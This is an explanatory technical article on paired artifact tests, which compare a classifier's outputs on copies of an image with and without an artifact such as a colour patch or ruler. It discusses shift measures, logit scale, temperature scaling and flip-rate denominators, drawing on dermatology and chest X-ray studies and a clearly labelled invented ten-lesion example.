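# Measuring how much a classifier relies on an artifact by comparing paired inputs with and without it

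## What a paired artifact test measures

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as benign mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until its answers agree with the labels on thousands of pictures. It can learn to use any feature that helps it match the labels, whether that is the lesion or an artifact. An artifact is a feature that is irrelevant to the task but was associated with one class in the training data, such as a ruler or a coloured patch on the skin. Reliance is the degree to which the model's output depends on the artifact. A paired artifact test measures reliance by giving the model two copies of each picture, one with the artifact and one without, and recording how much the output changes. Researchers also call the underlying problem shortcut learning or spurious correlation.

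### How a classifier comes to use an artifact

Clinicians tend to measure skin lesions that look suspicious, and the ruler ends up in the photograph. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-diagnosis models, points out that rulers are therefore associated with melanoma for reasons unrelated to what melanoma looks like. Band-aids, by contrast, tend to appear near benign lesions in the public photographs of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), according to Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*.

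The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by how people collected the data. The habit of photographing suspicious lesions with a ruler would produce a correlation in any clinic that shares it. An archive that took its benign pictures from one hospital and its malignant ones from another could contain a correlation that exists nowhere else.

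The survey gives several reasons why a classifier often learns to rely on the artifact instead of the lesion. Training only optimises for answers that match the labels, however the model reaches them. If the artifact is easier to pick out than the medical signs, the model tends to learn it first. The medical signs may also be noisier, since some melanomas look much like moles, while a bright disc of colour is easy to recognise. A large model can even memorise the training pictures that lack the artifact, so it never needs to learn the medical signs properly.

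### Why test accuracy does not show it

Developers normally judge a classifier on test images kept out of training. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, describe a dermatology case in which this check fails. They retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the ISIC archive. Elliptical coloured patches, used for colour calibration, appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The team adapted the final layers of VGG16, a standard pretrained image network, to tell malignant from benign on a random 80% of the images, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

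A random split gives the test set the same peculiarity as the training set, which here is that only benign images contain patches. On this test set the classifier reached a sensitivity of 0.902 (the share of malignant images that it called malignant) and a specificity of 0.750 (the share of benign images that it called benign). Without the patch-bearing images, specificity was only 0.537, so those images had raised it. Sensitivity did not change, because no malignant test image had a patch. The dangerous case, a melanoma photographed next to a patch, was missing from the test set, so no score averaged over that set could reflect it. When Nauta and colleagues inserted patches into 361 malignant test images, sensitivity on those images fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

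They then painted artificial skin over the patches in the training images and trained the classifier again. We call a model uncorrected before such a procedure and corrected after it. The two models performed similarly on the ordinary test set, where the corrected model had a sensitivity of 0.868 and a specificity of 0.775. On the malignant images with inserted patches, the corrected model's sensitivity was 0.512, which is poor but far better than the uncorrected model's 0.191.

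More recent work on chest X-rays varies the strength of the false correlation in steps. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. The view, which is the direction the beam passed through the patient (front to back or back to front), served as the artifact. At the weakest of ten settings, 17.9% of the back-to-front training images and 9.9% of the front-to-back ones showed an effusion. At the strongest, the figures were 81.0% and 0.6%. The test sets had the same bias.

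For every test image, the team generated a counterpart with the opposite view. The share of predictions that changed between the two rose from 11% at the weakest bias setting to 47% at the strongest. The AUC on the real images (the chance that the model scores a randomly picked diseased image above a randomly picked healthy one) drifted down as the bias grew, but stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. An AUC of 0.72 has many possible causes, so it would not by itself identify the view as the problem.

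A test set without the correlation would also expose the problem. As Xing and colleagues note, such a set is not always available, and editing existing images removes the need for it.

### The pair, the outputs and the shift

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, the logit. A softmax or similar function then turns the logits into probabilities. When there are only two classes, a single logit *z* for melanoma is enough, and the probability of melanoma is

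*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 3 to about 0.95. Some two-class networks, including VGG16 as Nauta and colleagues used it, have one output for each class. For these networks, *z* is the melanoma score minus the benign score.

Turning a score into a diagnosis requires a decision threshold, the value above which the model's answer counts as "melanoma". Nauta and colleagues chose a probability of 0.4 (a logit of about −0.41) instead of the obvious 0.5 (a logit of 0), partly to catch more cancers. Moving the threshold changes the diagnoses but not the logits, so any measure that counts diagnoses depends on this choice.

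A pair consists of a clean copy and an artifact copy: two versions of one input, without and with the artifact, otherwise the same. For pair *i*, the shift is the output on the artifact copy minus the output on the clean copy:

Δ*ᵢ* = *z*(artifact copy *i*) − *z*(clean copy *i*).

One can also compute this difference in probabilities instead of logits. With a melanoma logit, a negative shift means that the artifact moved the model towards "benign". A tester can insert a patch into the original photograph or paint one out, and in both cases subtracts the output without the patch from the output with it. Published figures do not always follow this convention. Nauta and colleagues subtract the output for the original image from the output for the edited one, which reverses the sign when the edit removes an artifact.

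The tester needs to see only the model's outputs, not its internals. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, list this as an advantage of changing the input. They add that the method works for any architecture and that a person can look at the edited image and judge whether the edit did what it should.

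Data poisoning, a term from computer security, means deliberately planting a false correlation in someone's training data. The attacked class, a term from the same field, is the class whose training images carried the artifact, so that the model may take the artifact as evidence for that class. The term applies even when nobody planted the artifact. In the ISIC patch case, the attacked class is the benign class. Researchers sometimes plant the correlation themselves so that they know how strong it is. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, inserted an imitation microscope lens into a chosen percentage of the melanoma images in an ISIC dataset, which makes melanoma the attacked class. The classifier relied more on the lens as that percentage increased.

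In a poisoned test set, every image carries the artifact, whatever its class. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) builds one by inserting the artifact into the original test images, then compares the model's performance on the two sets.

A tester can use a collection of pairs to compute average shifts, the share of pairs in which the predicted class changes, accuracy on the poisoned test set, differences between classes, and curves of the output against the artifact's size or opacity (the dose).

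### Why the same image twice

An easier method, which needs no editing, is to compare the model's performance on test images that happen to have a patch with its performance on those that don't. But the two groups also differ in other ways, and the figures from Nauta and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters.

Nauta and colleagues' uncorrected model had a specificity of 0.999 on benign images with patches and 0.537 on benign images without them, a gap of 0.462. When they painted out the patches, specificity on the same images fell to 0.788. That drop of 0.211 is less than half the gap. The remaining 0.251 is the difference between two groups of images that both lack visible patches. They suggest that patches occur more often in images that are more clearly benign and therefore easier to classify.

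The corrected model had a specificity of 0.999 on images with patches and 0.586 on images without them, so comparing the two groups would still suggest heavy reliance on the patch. But painting out the patches lowered the first figure only to 0.993. On benign images, then, this model hardly uses the patch, and almost the whole gap between the groups comes from other differences between the images. If the patches had instead been on unusually difficult lesions, the difficulty would have masked part of their effect. The groups can't be compared for malignant images, because the archive has none with patches.

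Penzel and Denzler make the general argument using Pearl's causal hierarchy, which ranks questions by the kind of data needed to answer them. Questions about which things occur together are on the lowest level. Questions about what happens when somebody changes something, such as whether the model's output depends on the patch, are above it. By a theorem, the levels are almost always distinct, so data from the lower level does not in general answer a question on the higher one.

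Rane and colleagues saw this in practice when they audited a classifier that had never seen the microscope artifact in training. They used a linear probe, a common tool for checking whether a feature can be read from a model's internal activations, and repeated the audit on datasets in which the correlation between artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The artifact's importance, as measured by the probe, rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across all audited features, although the model stayed the same. This cannot happen within a pair, because both copies show the same lesion on the same skin through the same camera, and whatever makes the image easy or hard is present on both sides of the subtraction.

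A difference in the classifier's output between the two copies is evidence of reliance on the artifact only to the extent that the copies are otherwise the same. An inserted patch may cover part of the lesion, and an edited image may look unlike anything in the training data.

Pahde and colleagues warn in *Reveal to Revise* that inserted artifacts may overlap clinically informative features, and Nauta and colleagues excluded 131 of their 492 malignant test images because the patch had landed on the lesion. In the remaining images, inserting patches still cut the corrected model's sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, though its training images had contained no patches. Painting skin over the same spot produced no comparable drop, so the patch's position doesn't explain the result. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the patches were unfamiliar to the model. If so, unfamiliarity may also explain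 some of the uncorrected model's much larger drop. But unfamiliar patches don't always have this effect. When Penzel and Denzler blended patches into ten melanoma images, classifiers trained without patches largely ignored them, while those trained with patches on benign images reacted strongly.

### Ten invented lesions

The figures in the following table are invented, and are small and round to make the arithmetic easy to check. They describe an imaginary classifier that outputs a single melanoma logit and answers "melanoma" when the logit is above 0 and "benign" when it is below 0. In its training data, coloured patches were associated with benign lesions, so benign is the attacked class. Each row is one pair, and the artifact copy is the same photograph with a patch in it.

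| Lesion | True class | Logit, clean copy | Logit, artifact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Malignant | 5 | 4 |
| M2 | Malignant | 3 | 3 |
| M3 | Malignant | 2 | 2 |
| M4 | Malignant | 2 | −2 |
| M5 | Malignant | 1 | −2 |
| B1 | Benign | −1 | −2 |
| B2 | Benign | −2 | −3 |
| B3 | Benign | −3 | −3 |
| B4 | Benign | −4 | −4 |
| B5 | Benign | 1 | −1 |

For lesion M4 the shift is −2 − 2 = −4: adding the patch moved the melanoma logit four units towards "benign".

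## Average shifts in logits and probabilities

A natural first summary of a set of pairs is the average of their shifts. With *n* pairs, the mean signed shift is

mean signed shift = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ*) / *n*.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect as the classifier's expected output when someone adds the concept to an image, minus its expected output when someone removes it. Statisticians call this difference the average treatment effect. They tested the measure on a network that classified bars as horizontal or vertical. In its training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They recoloured each test bar, changed nothing else, and averaged the changes in the output. The average was zero, because the network gave the same answer whatever the colour.

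The average shift can also be zero because shifts in opposite directions cancel, as would happen if a patch pushed half the lesions towards "benign" and the other half equally far towards "melanoma". The mean absolute shift avoids this by dropping the minus signs before averaging. The median shift is the middle value when the shifts are sorted, or the average of the two middle values when the number of pairs is even. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for measuring how concepts affect language models, similarly defines the effect on a single input, the average effect and its absolute size separately.

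The next table gives the shifts for the ten invented lesions, first in logits and then in probabilities.

| Lesion | Logit shift | Probability, clean copy | Probability, artifact copy | Probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | −1 | 0.993 | 0.982 | −0.011 |
| M2 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0 |
| M3 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| M4 | −4 | 0.881 | 0.119 | −0.762 |
| M5 | −3 | 0.731 | 0.119 | −0.612 |
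| B1 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.119 | −0.150 |
| B2 | −1 | 0.119 | 0.047 | −0.072 |
| B3 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0 |
| B4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |
| B5 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | −0.462 |
| **Mean** | −1.2 | | | −0.207 |
| **Median** | −1 | | | −0.042 |

No lesion moved towards "melanoma", so the mean absolute shifts are 1.2 in logits and 0.207 in probability. If the patch had instead raised the logits of M2 and M3 by 3 each, the mean signed shift in logits would have been only −0.6, while the mean absolute shift would have been 1.8. The signed mean is useful when the tester expects a shift in a particular direction, as with a patch that was correlated with benign lesions in training. The absolute mean counts shifts in both directions, but it also includes every small shift that the editing causes. It is therefore above zero even for a model that ignores the artifact, unless the edit changes nothing else.

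In *DeCoDEx*, Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) measure the absolute shift in a classifier's prediction and call it "counterfactual prediction gain". They trained a classifier on chest X-rays in which a black dot usually accompanied fluid around the lung. They then edited X-rays with an image generator, using the classifier to steer it towards the opposite diagnosis. The average gain was 0.592 with a version of the generator that mostly added or removed the dot, and 0.559 with a version that left the dot alone and changed the signs of disease. Because such different edits produced almost equal gains, the gain alone does not show whether the classifier responded to the dot or to the disease.

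### Why the two scales disagree

The patch lowered the logits of M1 and B1 by 1 each. The probability of melanoma fell by 0.011 for M1 and by 0.150 for B1, about thirteen times as much.

The reason lies in the curve that turns a logit into a probability. Its slope is

d*p*/d*z* = e^(−*z*) / (1 + e^(−*z*))² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The slope is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and approaches zero as *p* nears 0 or 1. This flattening at both ends is called saturation. M1 starts at *p* = 0.993, where the slope is 0.007, and ends at 0.982, where it is 0.018, so its probability falls by 0.011 over the step. B1 starts at 0.269, where the slope is 0.197, and ends at 0.119, where it is 0.105, so the same step lowers its probability by 0.150.

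With two classes, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, *z* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A logit shift of −1 therefore divides the odds of melanoma by e, about 2.7, whatever the starting odds. The odds fall from about 148 to about 55 for M1 and from 0.37 to 0.14 for B1. The patch has the same effect on the logit in both images, but how much the probability changes also depends on its value without the patch.

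*Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama 2, gives an extreme example. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point but requires a logit increase of 9.22. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the same problem for experiments that replace parts of a language model's internal activity and compare its output before and after. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

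Measuring effects in probabilities rather than logits can change a study's findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured the effects of one set of interventions on the language model GPT-2 XL both ways. A ratio measuring how concentrated the effect was at one position in the sentence was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With a different method of corrupting the input, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

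Saturation can make a model that relies heavily on an artifact look harmless. If most of the test images are clear melanomas and obvious moles, the model is nearly certain about all of them, and even a logit shift of −2 hardly changes the probabilities. The same shift from a patch could change the diagnosis of a borderline lesion.

Logits have the opposite weakness because they are unbounded. A lesion that moves from 12 to 8 contributes as much to the mean as M4, but its probability of melanoma stays above 0.999 and no doctor would notice the change. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cut logits off at 15 in either direction, which affected up to 4.38% of the generated images for one type of network. The median is less sensitive to such extremes. It also fell much further than the mean when the table switched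 to probabilities, because M4, M5 and B5 account for most of the total on that scale. Reporting both scales takes almost no extra work, since one run of the model produces both.

### More than two classes

With several classes, each probability depends on all the logits through the softmax function:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*_K)).

Adding the same constant *c* to every logit multiplies each term in the softmax by e^*c*. This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change. They depend only on the differences between logits, so the logit of a single class has no fixed zero point. Suppose a classifier chooses between melanoma, mole and keratosis (a harmless scaly growth). The table shows one clean copy and two possible outcomes for its artifact copy.

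| Image | Melanoma logit | Mole logit | Keratosis logit | Probability of melanoma | Melanoma minus mole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.844 | 2 |
| Artifact copy, outcome A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.844 | 2 |
| Artifact copy, outcome B | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.265 | −1 |

In outcome A, the melanoma logit rises by 1 but the diagnosis stays the same. In outcome B, the melanoma logit is unchanged, but the model's answer changes to "mole". A tester who recorded only the melanoma logit would find an effect in A, which is harmless, and miss the dangerous change in B.

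The margin, which is the logit of one class minus the logit of another, removes the arbitrary constant. It doesn't change in outcome A and falls by 3 in outcome B. When the tester knows the attacked class, the obvious choice is the true class minus the attacked class. In a two-class model this margin is the single logit *z* from the ten-lesion table. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the margin most when different measures disagree, but they warn that it can produce false positives. An edit that damages the model's processing tends to pull the logits together, which shrinks the margin as if the artifact were evidence for the other class. An unfamiliar or badly blended patch could have this effect on an image classifier. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two classes separately to find out which one moved.

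The margin between two classes also doesn't reflect changes in a third class's logit. If the patch raised only the keratosis logit, from 0 to 6, the margin between melanoma and mole would stay at 2, but the model's answer would change to "keratosis".

The log-probability of melanoma, log *p*, takes all the classes into account and does not depend on the arbitrary constant, but it saturates near *p* = 1. In the ten-lesion table, it falls by only 0.011 for M1 and by 0.814 for B1, although the logit shift is −1 for both. The log-odds of one class against all the others, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), does not saturate there. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) switched to log-odds because several image crops had probabilities too close to 100% to rank. In outcome B, the log-odds of melanoma fall by 2.7, from 1.69 to −1.02.

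### Comparing an uncorrected model with a corrected one

Testers often want to know whether a correction procedure reduced a model's reliance on the artifact. Comparing the mean logit shifts of the original and corrected models may not show this, because the two models may use different logit scales.

Suppose that a procedure halved every logit in the ten-lesion table and did nothing else. The corrected model would give the same diagnosis as before for all twenty images, and the patch would still turn M4, M5 and B5 from "melanoma" into "benign". Yet the mean logit shift would shrink from −1.2 to −0.6, and the mean probability shift from −0.207 to −0.130. Either number would suggest that the procedure had removed a good part of the reliance. (The probability shift of M1 would grow, from −0.011 to −0.043, because halving brings that lesion down from the flat end of the curve.)

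The scale of logits often differs between models. *STAMP* (2026), a method that predicts how well image models will handle new kinds of data, compares each model's outputs on pairs of images. It first rescales each model's outputs, because the size of the logits varies with the architecture. Scale also depends on the training objective. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compares networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, to networks trained with squared error. The logits of the cross-entropy networks had to be divided by about 15 to match those of the squared-error networks. Many correction procedures involve further training, often with a changed objective or changed data, so there is no reason to expect them to preserve the scale.

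One way to correct for the scale of the logits is to divide the mean logit shift by the standard deviation of the model's logits on ordinary images. In the ten-lesion table, the clean logits have a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the standardised shift is about −0.45. Halving all the logits halves both the mean shift and the standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same.

Rahman and colleagues used an image generator with adjustable settings for seven features that dermatologists look for, such as pigmentation. They moved one setting at a time from 0 to 1 and recorded the change in each classifier's melanoma logit. These features are legitimate medical signs, not artifacts, but the measure is the same paired logit shift.

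As a check, they included a classifier trained on shuffled labels, so that it could not have learned anything about melanoma. Its largest shift was 0.091 logits, against a median of 3.99 for the real melanoma classifiers. The ratio of 0.023 was well below the limit of 0.25 that they had set beforehand. But the shuffled-label classifier's logits hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. When the shifts were divided by these standard deviations, the ratio was 0.47, well over the limit.

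A genuine response can also look weak when a classifier's logits have a small standard deviation. Three of their classifiers had learned to recognise only pigmentation, yet the pigmentation setting moved their logits by only 0.3 to 0.9. The logits of comparable classifiers for two other features moved by 4.4 to 8.5. The pigmentation classifiers' logits covered a narrow range, and standardised measures still separated these classifiers from the ones with shuffled labels.

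Standardising magnifies noise when the standard deviation is near zero. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels and used all 18 to see how large a standardised response can be when the labels are unrelated to the images. The melanoma classifiers' response to pigmentation was about four times as large. The standard deviation also depends on the test images. If many of them contain the artifact, its effect increases the standard deviation and makes a reliant model's standardised shift look smaller, so it is better to compute the standard deviation on the clean copies.

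The other common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by a single positive number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the true labels the highest total log-probability on a set of images not used in training (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). The search is easy because there is a single best value as long as the model gets at least one of these images wrong. If it gets them all right, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of every prediction. This can happen with small sets, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1. The method also works when only the model's probabilities are available, because their logarithms can be used in place of the logits.

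Dividing the logits by a temperature never changes which class has the highest probability, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling has this property. Temperature scaling therefore undoes the halving in the example above without changing any diagnosis at the ordinary threshold. It can change diagnoses at other thresholds. With the cut-off of 0.4 that Nauta and colleagues used for melanoma, a lesion at 0.43 can fall below the cut-off when the model becomes more confident. With three or more classes, rescaling can also change which of two images the model is more confident about, though *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) finds that this happens only when the logits are finely balanced.

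A single scaling factor cannot account for every difference between models. For example, a correction may shrink the logits of obvious lesions but leave those of borderline lesions unchanged. It may also add a constant to every melanoma logit. The constant cancels in the logit shift but still changes the probability shift, because it moves every lesion to a different part of the curve that maps logits to probabilities.

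The fitted temperature also depends on the calibration images. If patches appear only on benign lesions in those images, as in the ISIC archive, an uncorrected model that uses the patch will be confident and correct on the patched ones. Fitting the temperature then favors confidence that comes from the reliance the tester is trying to measure. Calibrating on images without the artifact avoids this.

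### Coloured dots on skin without a lesion

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies an artifact test to large multimodal models, which take images and text as input and write text in reply. These models have no list of diagnoses and no melanoma logit, so the tester has to construct the output to compare.

At each step, such a model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The tester supplies the picture and the start of a sentence, such as "Based on the image, this lesion is", and looks up the probability that "malignant" comes next. If the word consists of several tokens, the tester adds up the log-probability of each token given those before it. Janizek and colleagues then divide the sum by the number of tokens, so that longer words are not at a disadvantage.

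This figure depends on the probabilities of all the other words the model might have written. Suppose that on a clean image "malignant" has a probability of 0.02 and "benign" 0.06, with the rest spread over other words. If an artifact doubles both, the log-probability of "malignant" rises by 0.69, although "benign" is still three times as likely. To avoid this, a tester can divide the probability of "malignant" by the sum of the two, which gives 0.25 both with and without the artifact. Janizek and colleagues did this with the words "positive" and "negative" in a preliminary experiment on coloured shapes. For the skin images, they used the log-probability of "malignant" alone.

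Visual concept ranking searches a model's internal activity for the visual concepts that influence its answer. In a test on OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, adding example images with diagnoses to the prompt improved performance on darker skin and worsened it on lighter skin. In the ranking, the concepts "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) appeared to raise the model's probability of malignancy. The images that best matched these concepts showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. At least one of these concepts was significant for darker skin both with and without examples in the prompt, but for lighter skin only without examples.

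To test the effect of purple dots, Janizek and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 to generate close-ups of lighter and darker skin. They placed four dots, each with a radius of 30 pixels, at random positions on each image. They made ten slightly rotated, moved or cropped versions of each image to reduce the influence of any one picture. They used one prompt with no example images and another with 4 malignant and 12 benign examples, balanced between lighter and darker skin. They then subtracted the mean log-probability of "malignant" without dots from the mean with dots.

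As predicted, the dots had an effect on darker skin with both prompts, but on lighter skin only with the prompt that had no examples. Janizek and colleagues plot the sizes of the shifts and describe only this pattern in words. The comparison between the two prompts needs care because sixteen examples, three quarters of them benign, may change the model's general confidence, as a correction procedure may. The comparison between skin tones under the same prompt is more reliable, because if the examples had weakened all the model's responses, the effect should have shrunk on darker skin too.

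None of these images contained a lesion, which helps because the dots cannot cover any medical evidence and the model has no real diagnosis to weigh against them. But the sentence it had to complete was about "this lesion", and the dots were the only spots on the skin. The model may have treated a dark purple dot as the lesion, which would be a different mistake from treating ink beside a mole as a sign of malignancy. The test also doesn't show how large the shift would be next to an obvious melanoma or an ordinary mole, where other evidence would also affect the model's output. Since neither "benign" nor "malignant" is correct for bare skin, the shift cannot be converted into a number of wrong diagnoses.

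An earlier study, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), compared photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks from a surgical pen. The melanoma classifier it tested, which had European approval as a medical device, gave higher melanoma probabilities to the marked lesions. With the marks, the share of benign moles that the classifier correctly called benign fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. This shows that ink can mislead a classifier when a lesion is present, but the study tested a different model, so it does not show whether ink would mislead OpenFlamingo in the same situation.

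Janizek and colleagues also compared patches of skin on a neutral background with patches pasted onto pictures of faces and scalps. The larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave "malignant" a significantly lower probability on faces and scalps. The whole background changed, including its colours, its texture and the apparent distance of the camera, so the shift measures the combined effect of these changes and does not isolate the effect of the body part.

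## Flip rates and the choice of denominator

Halving every logit in the ten-lesion table changed the mean shifts but left every diagnosis as it was. Counting changed diagnoses therefore avoids the problem of logit scale. A pair flips when the model predicts one class for the clean copy and another for the artifact copy. The flip rate is the share of pairs that flip:

flip rate = (number of pairs that flip) / *n*.

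In the table, the patch flips M4, M5 and B5 from "melanoma" to "benign", so the flip rate is 3/10, or 30%.

A directed flip rate counts only flips towards the attacked class, or only flips away from it. If a model has learned to treat the patch as evidence for "benign", most flips should go towards "benign". Flips the other way suggest a different cause, such as a patch that covers part of the lesion. All three flips in the table go towards the attacked class.

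Papers on image editing also use "flip rate" in a different sense. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, report a "flip ratio", the share of edited images that a classifier assigns to the edit's target class. Xing and colleagues use "flip rate" in a similar sense for their X-ray generator and call the share of changed diagnoses the "change rate". A high flip rate in the editing sense is good because it means the edits worked.

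### What to divide by

A harmful flip replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, and a repairing flip does the reverse. M4 and M5 are harmful flips. B5 is a repairing flip, because the model called this benign lesion "melanoma" without the patch and "benign" with it. These three flips can give three quite different rates, depending on the denominator.

| Flips counted | Divided by | Rate | What it measures |
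|---|---|---|---|
| M4, M5, B5 | All 10 pairs | 30% | How often the patch changes the diagnosis in this set of images |
| M4, M5, B5 | The 6 pairs called melanoma without the patch | 50% | How often the patch turns a "melanoma" answer into "benign" |
| M4, M5 | The 9 pairs diagnosed correctly without the patch | 22% | How often the patch spoils a correct diagnosis |

The flip rate over all pairs can be computed without knowing the true diagnoses or guessing which class is attacked. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) measures this rate for models that diagnose patients from stacks of MRI slices. Reversing the order of the slices, which leaves the anatomy the same, changed Gemini-2.5-Pro's prediction in 21.1% of T2 cases (T2 is a type of MRI scan) and GPT-5.4's in 14.4%. Reversing the order of the answer labels changed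 the prediction of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, in 67.8% of T2 cases.

The weakness of this rate is that it depends on the mix of images. Suppose the tester added ten lesions like B4, which the model calls benign with or without the patch. The rate over all pairs would fall from 30% to 15%, although neither the model nor the patch has changed. The rate among lesions the model called melanoma would stay at 50%, because it leaves out lesions already called benign, which can't flip towards benign however strongly the model relies on the patch.

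The 22% measures the damage the patch does, and calculating it requires the true diagnoses. It leaves out B5, where the patch happened to produce the right answer. That flip is as much a sign of reliance on the patch as the one in M4, even though a doctor might welcome it.

The patch experiments by Nauta and colleagues show how easy it is to mix up denominators. Of the 361 malignant images with inserted patches, 69.5% flipped to "benign". They describe this as a share of the images that the classifier had first diagnosed correctly, but it equals the fall in sensitivity over all 361 images, from 0.886 to 0.191. The classifier diagnosed about 320 of the images correctly before the insertion, and about 251 of those flipped, which is 78%.

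When the patches were painted out of benign images, 21.1% flipped from benign to malignant. This is far below the 69.5% for malignant images, but it does not show weaker reliance, because only 21.2% of the benign images could flip. The classifier called the rest benign even without the patches. More than 99% of the images that could flip did, so by this measure the patch had a larger effect on benign images than on malignant ones. One possible reason is that the false alarms lay closer to the threshold than the true melanomas did.

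Dividing by only the pairs that could flip can also mislead, because there may be very few of them. The corrected model called only 0.7% of the benign images malignant after the patches were painted out. If the test set held a fifth of the archive's patch-bearing images, that is about 13 images, of which about 11 flipped. A flip rate of roughly 85% looks alarming, even though the model hardly uses the patch on benign images. Publishing the counts with the rate would show how few images are involved.

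Unequal classes cause a similar confusion. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) inserted artifacts into a test set of 6,509 benign and 1,021 malignant images and averaged the results over five versions of each artifact. For a classifier trained on real photographs, the flips were as follows, with percentages that are consistent with using the size of each class as the denominator.

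| Inserted artifact | Malignant to benign | Benign to malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 24 (2.39%) | 104 (1.60%) |
| Ruler | 76 (7.48%) | 5 (0.07%) |
| Dense hair | 90 (8.81%) | 19 (0.29%) |

The frames caused more than four times as many flips to "malignant" as to "benign", but malignant images flipped to "benign" at a higher rate than benign images flipped to "malignant". The test set has more than six benign images for every malignant one, so even a low flip rate among benign images produces many flips. The counts describe what would happen in a clinic with this mix of patients, while the rates are better for comparing the two directions.

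The rulers also show why the direction of each flip is worth recording. In a sample that Mikołajczyk and colleagues labelled by hand, rulers appeared in 28.7% of malignant images and 21.1% of benign ones. A classifier that had learned this association should move towards "malignant" when a ruler is added, yet almost all the flips went the other way. The inserted rulers did affect the classifier, but the association in the training data doesn't explain the direction of the effect. A flip rate over all 7,530 images would have been 1.1% and would not have shown this.

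### Flips and accuracy

Flips and accuracy are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose that *a* pairs are correct on both copies, *h* flip harmfully, *r* flip in the repairing direction and *w* are wrong on both copies. The accuracy on the clean copies is (*a* + *h*)/*n*. The accuracy on the artifact copies, which is the accuracy on a poisoned test set, is (*a* + *r*)/*n*. Subtracting the clean accuracy from the artifact accuracy cancels *a* and leaves

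change in accuracy = (*r* − *h*) / *n*.

In the ten-lesion table, *a* = 7, *h* = 2, *r* = 1 and *w* = 0. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, a change of (1 − 2)/10, or −10 percentage points, while 30% of the predictions flip. If M5 had not flipped, one harmful and one repairing flip would have remained, leaving accuracy at 90% with a flip rate of 20%. McNemar's test, a significance test for paired data, also compares *h* and *r*.

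With two classes, every flip is either harmful or repairing, so the flip rate is (*h* + *r*)/*n*. A reader who knows the flip rate and the change in accuracy can then work out both kinds:

*h*/*n* = (flip rate − change in accuracy) / 2,

*r*/*n* = (flip rate + change in accuracy) / 2.

For the ten lesions this gives (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20 and (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10. On the malignant images of Nauta and colleagues, the uncorrected model had a flip rate of 69.5% and its sensitivity fell by 69.5 percentage points, so adding the patch did not correct any of the melanomas it had misdiagnosed.

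With three or more classes, a flip can also replace one wrong answer with another. If the model's answer for a melanoma changes from "mole" to "keratosis", its accuracy stays the same. The flip rate includes these pairs, so the two formulas above no longer work. The tester should also count flips into the attacked class separately from flips into other classes, since an edit that merely disturbs the model could cause the latter.

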